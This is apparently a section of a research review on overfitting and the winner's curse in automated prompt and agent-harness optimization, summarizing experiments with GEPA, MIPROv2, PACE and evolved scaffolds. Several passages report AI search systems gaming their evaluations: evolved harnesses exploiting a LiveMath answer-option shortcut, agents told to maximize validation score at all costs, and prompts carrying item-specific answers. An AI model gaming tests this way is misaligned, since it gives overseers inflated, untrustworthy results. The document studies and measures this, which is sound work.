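The two classical defences both limit what the evaluator reveals. One is Thresholdout, the reusable holdout algorithm by Dwork and colleagues. The analyst can see the training set, but only the algorithm can access the holdout set. For each query, such as the accuracy of one prompt, the algorithm compares the averages on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of queries it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of the queries overfit.

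A prompt search could use its feedback items as the training set and its selection items as the holdout, but small selection sets make this difficult. The noise has to hide the effect of any single item, and on a 16-item set one item can change the score by about 6 points. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, checking 60 prompts to within 10 points at 95% confidence would take more than a million holdout items, even with a budget of one. Worst-case proofs give loose constants, so far smaller sets would probably be enough in practice, but sets of 16 are very unlikely to be.

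Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It gives a submission a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Its error is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), however the submissions are chosen. A version that needs no tuning sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In the random-label attack, each list that earns a new score raises the score the next list must beat, so only about log k lists earn one and the bias stays small. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. That contest had seen little overfitting, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

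Search loops generally use neither defence. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reports that nearly all self-improving agents keep a change whenever the score goes up. This rule is a Ladder with a margin of zero if the proposer sees no scores. OPRO and ShinkaEvolve depart further from the Ladder by putting the scores in the proposer's prompt.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a Ladder in a search loop, with agents based on Claude developing machine learning models for eight datasets. Some agents saw full validation scores, while others learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well or better. For 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, the paper's bound puts the measured accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within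 4.7 at the seventh. With 16 items, the same formula gives 83 points at the seventh, so one-bit feedback alone guarantees almost nothing for a small set.

Bertran and colleagues also suggest that reuse often does less damage than the theory allows because successful strategies tend to be short. A fresh agent given only a 32-token description and the training data could largely reproduce the results, and a description that short can't carry much information about particular validation items. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models scored more than 10% better on validation than on held-out data. Those advantages disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short description.

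### A pre-registered test

Hu and Tang measured the effect in ordinary prompt searches, after fixing their hypotheses and tests in a dated plan before the first run. The four settings were a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of their three tasks and a 7-billion-parameter one on TREC. Each search reused one selection set for 20 rounds. The proposer's examples of failures came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved only the measurement. They ran every combination of acceptance rule and set size eight times in each setting and measured true accuracy on 600 new held-out items.

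With greedy acceptance, the averages in percentage points were:

| Setting | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Inflation fell from 13–20 points to 1–5, a statistically significant drop in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points during the search while real accuracy fell slightly.

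The larger set also produced better prompts in 15 of 16 paired runs on TREC. On GSM8K, the difference was within the noise, and no rule or set size gained more than 3.1 points. A more accurate evaluator presumably helps only if the proposer writes prompts worth selecting. Scoring on 256 items also takes sixteen times as much compute.

These figures are well below the theoretical limit. Each round had five possible outcomes (one of four rewrites accepted, or none), so a 20-round search could reach at most 5^20 candidates. At 95% confidence, Gallego's counting argument then limits the inflation to 26 points with 256 items but gives no useful limit with 16.

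### Lock-in

Inflated scores from earlier rounds also affect later decisions. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 70%, but it got 15 of the 16 messages right. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 80% gets about 13 right on average. It must get all 16 right to replace the incumbent, which happens about 3% of the time if its answers are independent of the incumbent's. If both were scored on a fresh set, the new prompt would usually win or tie. Hu and Tang use the term *lock-in* for this situation, in which a lucky incumbent blocks real improvements because they have to beat its inflated score. A rewrite that keeps whatever suited the incumbent to these messages has a better chance of replacing it.

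In the greedy runs with 16 items, the incumbent's inflation exceeded the starting prompt's by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half of the run. Replacing an already selected incumbent overstated the gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points predicted for a fresh set. This is consistent with lock-in, because a candidate needs more than a small lucky gain to beat an incumbent whose own score was inflated by luck.

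It's less clear that lock-in does much harm. In separate runs with 256 selection items, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out set as well. In the last ten rounds, only 1.7% of rewrites beat the incumbent on the selection set, although 16% beat it on the held-out set. Most of those 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error, so many may not have been real improvements. Rewrites that were clearly better on the held-out set became rare about as quickly as rewrites that looked better on the selection set.

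Drawing a new selection set every round removes lock-in, but it may make the search worse. In one TREC setting with 64 items, loops with fresh sets replaced the incumbent 33 times over three runs, compared with 16 times for loops with a reused set. The average gain was 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with a reused set. When most rewrites are harmful, each fresh set gives them another chance to outscore the incumbent by luck, whereas the incumbent's inflated score on a reused set makes them harder to accept. This evidence is weak because there were only three runs and the fresh-set loops had fewer valid rewrites per round, but it agrees with the earlier result that a threshold of zero is too low when proposals are harmful on average.

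### Stricter acceptance rules

An alternative is to require better evidence before replacing the incumbent, which Shawn's PACE does with a betting game. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, like McNemar's test, uses only the items on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree. On each item, it bets half its wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. It accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), and more if there are losses.

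If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the search checks the wealth, so it can stop as soon as the result is clear, whereas an ordinary test needs a sample size fixed in advance. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run with a hundred useless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang point out that even this guarantee is lost if the search picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the items across rounds.

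Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that revised their own prompts, with 40 selection items in the main runs and 120 audit items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and deleting it was a large, known improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no gain on the audit items. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was the same under both rules. When the starting prompt was less severely handicapped, the available gain was about 18 points. PACE achieved 14 of them, while greedy acceptance achieved all 18.

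In a second experiment, the models sampled their answers at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run. Both experiments favour a strict rule, because the first contains one gain that any reasonable test would find and the second contains almost no real gains to miss. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE in both.

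Hu and Tang's searches on TREC offered several real gains of moderate size. Their pre-registered study compared greedy acceptance with three other rules. One was McNemar's test at the 5% level. *Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The *Bayes gate* is the Bayes rule with estimates from pilot runs. The held-out gains with 16 items were:

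| Setting | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Averaged over all settings, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison with the Bayes gate had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

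With McNemar's test as the gate, the search replaced the incumbent only three times in 32 runs. That did no harm on Banking77, where there was little to gain, but on TREC it blocked most of the improvement. The Bayes gate may have lost the advantage it had in single decisions because the incumbent's inflated score already acts as a threshold, and adding a second one blocks more good rewrites. Hu and Tang suggest that the inflated score acts as a threshold but didn't test this separately.

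The pre-registered runs didn't include PACE. On single decisions with 16 fresh items, its published version avoided greedy selection's average loss mainly because it accepted almost no candidates. In exploratory whole runs with three repetitions, a variant with adjustable bets never replaced the incumbent when it had 16 items, so it missed a 15.8-point gain on TREC and avoided a 5.4-point loss on Banking77. The later pre-registered runs did not reproduce that loss. With 64 items, the variant gained 16.0 points on TREC, close to greedy selection's 17.8.

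A strict rule therefore suits a prompt that is already near its best, or a system where every unnecessary change causes problems. It is a poor choice for a rough first prompt with a very small selection set. A confirmation step also doesn't make the winning score reliable if the search reuses the confirmation items. With 16 items, the winning score under select-then-confirm still ended up 10 to 18 points too high.

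## Tuning prompts automatically

The loops in the previous section keep one prompt and rewrite it. With a packaged optimizer such as GEPA or MIPROv2, the user must also split the labelled examples into a training pool and a selection set, and choose a budget. The first prompt, each of these decisions, and the optimizer's final choice can all introduce overfitting.

### The seed prompt

The first prompt, or *seed*, determines how much real improvement is possible. Hu and Tang had a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite its own one-sentence instruction. Held-out accuracy on TREC rose by 37 to 39 points, nearly all of it from the first rewrite. They then restarted the loop from the final instruction of an earlier run, and only 5% of the TREC rewrites improved on it. With 16 selection items, the selection score still rose by 14.8 points on average, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. With 256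 items, the selection score rose by 6.0 points and held-out accuracy by 4.6. A gain on a small selection set is therefore weaker evidence of real improvement when the seed is better.

A seed can also contain a fault that the search never finds. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K from what they identify as its official seed for the task, which asks for the final answer before the working. Because a language model writes its output in order, it has to answer before it has done any reasoning. Qwen3-4B got 23.81% of the test questions right with this seed, and swapping the two fields by hand raised that to 85.59%. GEPA never made the swap because the proposer kept attributing the errors to the model's arithmetic and reasoning, and the final prompt scored 13.50%.

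In a printed GEPA run with the same settings, the best selection score rose from 26% to 38%. Chance could hardly lift a prompt that scores 13.5% to 38% on the 50-item selection set, so something else may have differed between the two measurements. The fall to 13.50% is also a single result. With a different proposer, GEPA finished at 23.43%, about where it started. The proposer's failure to find the fault is better established because it happened in every configuration.

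Liu and colleagues fixed the problem using their own optimizer, VISTA, which gives the proposer a list of common prompt faults. VISTA scored 87.57% with the list but only 22.97% without it, and the first fault on the list is an answer field placed before the reasoning.

*ESPO* (2026) found GEPA much better at recovering from bad seed prompts. Starting from deliberately weak prompts, GEPA raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 31% to 71%. One of those seeds told the model to favor "negative" when classifying tweets, a fault that is easier to spot than the order of two fields. It therefore seems worth testing two or three differently structured seeds before running a search.

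### The training pool

GEPA first tests a rewritten prompt on the same few training items that led to the rewrite (three in Hu and Tang's runs). A prompt that includes the right answers to those items can pass this test. It then has to do well on the selection set, where copied answers are unlikely to help if the two sets don't overlap.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined runs in which the validation items also supplied the feedback. In the 17 runs that returned a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. Three of the 12 runs that improved on validation got worse on the test. Word-for-word copying was rare, since 16 of 19 final prompts shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark items, but that check misses paraphrases.

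### The budget and the final choice

Optimizers usually measure their budget in *metric calls*, each of which runs a prompt on one item and scores the result. A thousand calls allow about 62 passes over a 16-item selection set but fewer than four over a 256-item set. A larger set therefore makes each prompt's score more accurate but leaves enough calls to test fewer prompts.

OPRO chooses its final instruction by accuracy on the same training items that the proposer learns from, so nothing in the search is independent of them. Its developers, Yang and colleagues, reported in 2023 that training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy, but they did not use a validation set by default. They argued that overfitting does less harm if every instruction overfits by a similar amount, because the best instruction on the training items is then still the best on new ones. When they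 did set aside validation items, accuracy on them rose and fell along with training accuracy.

That argument defends OPRO's choice of instruction but not its score, and it is weakest when the instructions are nearly equal in quality.

MIPROv2 and GEPA choose prompts by their scores on a selection set that the proposer doesn't read. MIPROv2 writes all its instructions in advance, so the chosen prompt's score should be overstated by about as much as the ordinary winner's curse predicts. GEPA's overstatement should be larger because it builds new prompts from earlier winners on the same set. Hu and Tang's measurements fit this. With 16 items, MIPROv2's overstatement was 5.5 points on TREC and 6.6 on Banking77, somewhat below the 9.0 and 7.7 that the winner's curse formula predicts. GEPA's large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction.

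### GEPA and MIPROv2 with 16 and 256 items

For these measurements, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the prompts. Each optimizer had 256 training items and a selection set of 16 or 256. Hu and Tang ran every combination five times and scored the starting and returned prompts on 600 held-out items. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

| Search | Task | Selection gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Selection gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
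|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, 1,000 calls | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, 1,000 calls | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, 1,000 calls | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, 24 trials | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, 24 trials | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

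With 16 items, GEPA's selection scores showed twice the real gain on TREC. On the other two tasks, the logged scores improved by 25 points, although there was little or no real gain. Neither task left much room for improvement, because the model already scored 95% on GSM8K with the seed prompt, and the restarts began from a strong prompt that GEPA had produced in an earlier run.

On TREC, the gain was overstated by 19.6 points. The winner's inflated score accounts for 14.1 of these, and the other 5.5 come from the seed, which happened to score lower on the 16-item sets than on the held-out items. On one of these sets, the seed scored 30 points too low in the MIPROv2 runs, so almost any other prompt would have looked like an improvement.

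These figures concern the validation scores that GEPA uses to choose a prompt. They don't contradict GEPA's published results, because Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy on separate test sets.

GEPA's final prompts were about equally good with 16 items or 256, because the smaller set left more of the budget for search. Within 1,000 calls, the proposer wrote about 40 rewrites per run with 16 items and three to five with 256. In longer runs of 2,250 calls, GEPA's pool grew to 91 prompts with 16 items and nine with 256. In these longer runs, the held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256. On Banking77, it was 3.7 points with 16 items and 0.8 with 256. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the one on TREC had a standard error of 2.5 points, so five runs could easily be too few to detect a real difference of a few points.

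The small selection set probably wasted some of the extra search. For each run, Hu and Tang scored up to twelve of the prompts in GEPA's pool on the held-out items. On TREC with 16 selection items, the best of these beat the returned prompt by 4.9 points. Part of that margin is luck, because picking the highest held-out score also favors prompts that scored well by chance. Still, the result suggests searching with a small selection set and then rescoring the leading prompts on a larger one before choosing.

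*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) also supports doing less validation. It tested variants of GEPA with 20 full validation passes instead of 30, and one of the variants outperformed GEPA on seven of ten model-dataset combinations. Less validation may not explain this result, because the variants also search in parallel, and testing several of them gave more chances for one to beat GEPA.

With MIPROv2 on TREC, the larger set raised the held-out gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points and produced a better prompt in all five runs. On Banking77, the 16-item searches returned prompts that were on average 1.6 points worse than the seed, although the selection scores showed a gain of 5 points. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine instructions tied for first place, and MIPROv2 kept the earliest, which was the seed.

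This doesn't show that GEPA tolerates small selection sets better than MIPROv2. The GEPA runs used the same number of calls with either set, so they tried fewer prompts with the larger one. The MIPROv2 runs used the same number of trials and nearly the same proposed instructions, so the larger set took about sixteen times as many calls and only improved the choice among those instructions. With a fixed number of calls, MIPROv2 might also benefit from scoring more instructions on fewer items.

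### What overfitted prompts contain

The GEPA prompts that Liu and colleagues print include a lot of advice copied from single failures. One instruction is to verify calculations, with the example "250 + 375 + 320 = 945, not 940", which is useful only for a question with those numbers. Another warns about subtracting miles "in Example 7", which the proposer saw but the model answering the questions never will see.

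Some of the advice contradicts itself. In a run that started from the repaired seed, GEPA kept a prompt with the rule that "five times more" means five times the original, not six. A later example in the same prompt gives Bob's earnings as $12,000 when he makes five times more than $2,000, which is six times the original. This prompt scored 88% on the 50 selection items and its parent scored 86%, a difference of one question.

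In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general tendency of optimizers that learn from errors. The first rewrites add general guidance, and later ones add more and more details of particular cases. On TREC, most of these optimizers' improvement came in the first two or three steps. Their optimizer, GRACE, shows the proposer three successes along with three failures, which discourages it from rewriting everything around the failures. After five rejected rewrites in a row, GRACE has the proposer shorten the prompt by merging repeated rules and replacing specific instructions with general ones.

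The prompt optimizer GRACE reached 94.2% on TREC with at most 80 prompts, while the best competing optimizer reached 90.6% with about 300. However, Shi and colleagues ran each method's top validation prompts on the test set and reported the best test result. Because this also uses the test set to choose among prompts, all these scores are probably a little too high.

Specific advice isn't always harmful. Agrawal and colleagues present as a success a prompt for finding documents that answer multi-step questions, which includes the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example. The example illustrates a general rule, to look for the wider region when the first document covers only a small part of it. In *ESPO*'s comparison on similar questions, GEPA's prompt was almost three times as long as ESPO's and about as accurate. On tweets, GEPA's longer prompt was 6 points worse. Suspicious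 rules can be spotted by reading a prompt, but only held-out scores can show whether they do any damage.

### Other models and other tasks

A prompt can also overfit to the model it was tuned for. Testing on held-out items doesn't detect this, because the same model answers them. The overfitting matters only when the user switches to another model.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best prompt for each of seven models and tried it on the others. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13 improved all seven. Each prompt was picked for its top score in a single test run, so the gains on their own models are probably inflated, but that can't explain why some prompts made other models worse.

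Other studies also give mixed results. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts to help Qwen3.5-9B separate the overlapping conversations in a group chat. When used on Gemma-4-12B, the tuned task instructions mostly still beat the seed, but most of the prompts with a tuned chat format fell below it. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), most prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B also helped two models from other families. A plausible explanation is that descriptions of the task transfer better than adjustments to how one model reads its input.

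A strong model can also mask a fault in the prompt. Liu and colleagues used GEPA to tune the seed with the misplaced answer field on GPT-4.1-mini, then ran the tuned prompt on the weaker Qwen3-4B. It scored 22.74%, no better than the original seed. They suggest that the stronger model worked well enough despite the wrong order that the search received no signal to correct it.

Gains on one task also often fail to carry over to another. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked for the reason in the logs of three optimizers, covering five models and eleven benchmarks. Their main analysis compares 2,095 pairs of successive prompts. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, edits that added redundant or irrelevant information did about 6 points worse than other edits. On commonsense questions, such edits did about 3 points better. If this is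 right, the kinds of edits an optimizer learns to make on one benchmark can lower scores on another.

The evidence for this is thin. Of 60 combinations of edit type and task type, only two showed an association that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and neither was the result for commonsense questions. The data are also observational. Optimizers tend to add instructions when a prompt is already performing poorly, so the poor performance may have led to the added text rather than resulted from it.

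The task used for tuning may also affect how well a prompt transfers. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026), prompts tuned on complex, multi-step tasks helped most on other tasks in the same game. Prompts tuned on the simple task of opening a door did not transfer well.

### Whether to keep a final validation set

With few labelled examples, putting all of them in the selection set may help. Examples kept for a final check can't improve the prompt, and MIPROv2's results on TREC show that a larger selection set can lead to a much better prompt. Using all the examples is also right when the result only needs to work on those examples, as when Agrawal and colleagues use GEPA to search for faster code for given programming problems.

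In most other cases, the user has to decide whether to replace the old prompt, and the selection score is a poor basis for that decision. In the 16-item runs on Banking77, a user who followed MIPROv2's scores would have made a change that worsened the system on average. Without testing on separate examples, nobody would have noticed before the new prompt was in use.

When calls are the limit, as in the GEPA runs, enlarging the selection set brings no clear benefit, so the user can keep the remaining labelled examples for a final set with almost no loss. When labels are the limit, each example kept back makes the choice of prompt less reliable, but a final set is usually still worth having because only the seed and the winner need to be scored on it. In Hu and Tang's 16-item loops, scoring both on 64 unused items cut the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

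*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 validation tasks in its search, too few for a trustworthy score, and then compared the seed prompt with the winning prompt on 500 held-out tasks. The winning prompt's average reward was 0.079 higher, with 287 tasks improving and 147 getting worse, so the gain was real by that measure. But the final check used the same reward as the search, so it would not have revealed any flaw in that reward.

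## Choosing agent scaffolds when scores are noisy

A scaffold makes several model calls per question, so it costs more to score than a single prompt. Gideoni, Risi and Gal put the price at $1 to $10 per scaffold in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). One search with ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) cost $300 for what they estimate were about 50 scaffolds. To save money, searches typically score each scaffold on only about 100 answers, including repeated answers to the same questions.

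The same scaffold also gets a different score each time, especially if it runs an *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. The winner's curse is large when scores are noisy and the sets are small.

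### Three searches on competition maths

Gideoni and colleagues compared ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and plain random sampling. ADAS shows its proposer an archive of earlier scaffolds with their scores, evaluates the new scaffold it writes and adds that to the archive, a loop that *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls "sample-evaluate-iterate". Random sampling asks a model for 50 scaffolds independently, without any feedback, and keeps the top scorer. (It was also competitive in the paper's searches for mathematical bounds.)

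Every scaffold used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and could call it up to ten times per question. The selection set was the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, each answered three times. The test set was AIME 2025. For comparison, Gideoni and colleagues hand-wrote two scaffolds that ask the model each question five or ten times and return the most common answer. Nobody selected these majority votes for a high score, so the winner's curse doesn't affect them.

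The winners of all three searches lost more than 10% in accuracy between the two competitions, while the majority votes lost about 5%. The 2025 questions are probably harder, and the majority votes' loss is a rough measure of how much. All three winners also did worse than the majority votes on the test set.

With three evaluations per scaffold, random sampling seemed to be the best search method. Gideoni and colleagues then evaluated each winner ten times. The winners' accuracy on AIME 2024 fell even though the questions were the same, so the original scores were partly luck. The apparent difference between the search methods also disappeared. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating random sampling's in a single run.

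Luck could plausibly explain most of the extra loss. For a majority vote of five on AIME 2025, it takes about 60 answers per question to reduce the standard deviation of the score to 0.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three answers. With that much noise, the highest score among 50 equally good scaffolds would be about 5 points too high on average.

The experiment doesn't show that the three search algorithms are equally good. They used different proposers, and the test covered only one small model and one competition.

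### Testing the leaders again

Giving every scaffold 60 answers per question instead of the usual three would require twenty times as many answers. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend an *evaluation cascade*, which scores all candidates on a small set and then re-tests the top 20% with more repetitions. With 50 scaffolds, the first stage takes 4,500 answers at 90 per scaffold, and re-testing the best ten on 300 answers each takes another 3,000. The total of 7,500 is half the 15,000 needed to give all 50 scaffolds 300 answers, consistent with the paper's estimate that a cascade halves the cost.

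The second stage should use only new answers, because the old ones would carry over the luck that got a scaffold into the top ten. Even then, the winner's score tends to be too high because it is the highest of ten. With ten answers per question, each scaffold's score has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so if the ten were equally good, the winner's score would be almost 2 points too high on average.

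Gideoni and colleagues recommend basing the reported result on at least 300 *effective* test questions and including a 95% confidence interval. Repeats count towards the 300, so answering the 30 AIME questions ten times each is enough. If more questions are available, 300 different ones are better, because repeats can't reveal overfitting to particular questions.

### Consistent and erratic scaffolds

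An average score can also hide how much a scaffold's results vary between runs. In an example from the same paper, a consistent scaffold always scores 20%, and an erratic one scores 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the tenth. The erratic scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but the consistent one scores higher 90% of the time.

Suppose a search runs one consistent scaffold and seven erratic ones once each, and each erratic scaffold has a 10% chance of scoring 100%. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so the search will probably pick an erratic scaffold and report a perfect score.

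Gideoni and colleagues propose choosing by the *probability of dominance*, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every alternative:

P(A₁ > A₂, A₃, …, A_M)

To estimate each scaffold's probability of dominance, the search runs every scaffold several times. It then draws one recorded score per scaffold at random, many times over, and counts which scaffold scores highest in each draw, splitting ties evenly. In the example with eight scaffolds, the consistent one's probability is 0.9⁷, or 48%, and each erratic one's is about 7.5%.

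This measure doesn't account for the size of a win. Someone who runs a scaffold thousands of times and wants as many correct answers as possible should prefer the erratic scaffold. The measure also requires repeated scores, because with only one score per scaffold, a lucky score would beat the rest.

Random sampling with the cascade and the probability of dominance found a scaffold that beat all those chosen without them. That scaffold did about as well on the test set as the majority vote of ten, which requires no search.

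### Evolved harnesses against repeated attempts

More recent systems evolve the whole *harness*, which includes the agent's prompts, tools, memory and control code. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether evolving the harness is a better use of computation than trying each task several times. They gave every method a budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

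Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the original harness, and sequential refinement has each attempt revise the previous one. Harness evolution revises one harness for all tasks, while *harness scaling* revises a separate harness for each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three models and two runs:

| Method | Without unit tests, final answer | With unit tests, any of five attempts |
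|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution didn't help in the runs without unit tests, where a single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks. When unit tests guided the search, a single attempt with the evolved harness solved 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original. These were the same tasks the search had used.

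Wang and colleagues then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them on another 10, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each of those tasks is worth about 3 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small gain, but there was no sign of a large one.

Held-out tasks can't expose a shortcut that works on them too. LiveMath, a multiple-choice maths benchmark, often includes an answer option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) found this option in 21 of the 35 search questions, and it was the right answer every time. All three harness-evolution methods tested in the paper discovered the pattern. One evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that included this option, but only 31% of the others.

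Ding and colleagues separated the sources of each gain by disabling the shortcuts they could find in the evolved harness and giving the original harness as much computation as the evolved one. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and method with statistically significant gains, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

The remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement because it includes any gain from lucky selection, which isn't a shortcut in the code. On SWE-bench Verified, two harnesses had no detected shortcuts and used no extra computation, so their whole gain counted as remainder, but both did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

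### Good candidates that the search can't recognize

A search may fail because the proposer never writes a better candidate, or because the scores don't show which candidate is better. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, argue that the second problem is usually the bottleneck. They had a model write 100 *skills*, documents of advice for an agent, and ran each one 16 times on ten new Terminal-Bench tasks. The best skill solved 57.5% of tasks and the average skill 49.2%. Much of that lead could be luck, since the best skill was chosen for having the highest of 100 average scores. But when they picked the best skill for each task, the result was still 3.3 points higher than chance would produce if all the skills were equally good.

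On a second set of 100 skills, the search picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time when it used one run per task, which is about chance. Language-model judges that read the full record of each run did no better.

Zeng and colleagues also re-evaluated every version from 16 searches run with GEPA and a skill optimizer called SkillOpt-Lite. The searches had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. With eight new runs on each of the same tasks, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

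Noise also makes it hard to compare search methods, because each new search produces a different winner. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. A study would need about 5 independent searches per method on a spreadsheet benchmark, and 23 on Terminal-Bench, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Almost all the published results came from a single search.

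Some agents change themselves without comparing candidates. After each task, they write a lesson into a memory that they consult later. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two such methods three times each on web-browsing tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than without it. On one group of 180 tasks, adding memory widened the gap between the best and worst run from 4.4 to 7.8 points. Three runs give only a rough measure of spread, but it is plausible that memory increases it, since one early accident can affect every later task. For example, when a map website failed to load, an agent estimated the distance with a formula. This sometimes gave the right answer, so the agent stored the trick and used it increasingly often.

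Task order also mattered. One of the methods, ReasoningBank, gained 1.5 points on average in the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it lost 4.5 points. Giving the agent clearer information about the tasks and the website recovered 31% of the loss.

### Where evolved scaffolds hold up

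Gains are most reliable when the original harness has a serious defect. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) started from a 49-line harness and had the agent rewrite it five times, using 60 new tasks each time. The method keeps any version that runs, without comparing scores, so it can't select a version that scored well by chance. Three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 60.2% and 61.0% on held-out tasks. The original harness scored 55.7%, and Codex, OpenAI's harness, scored 59.6%.

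On five benchmarks not used in the rewriting, the average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9. Most of the gain came from one search benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90 because the new harness shortened long outputs that had crashed the old one. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could have been chance.

Accepting every new version is risky with a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness deleted too much of the agent's history and ended 9.2 points below the original harness. Even a fairly noisy comparison with the old version should reveal a loss that large.

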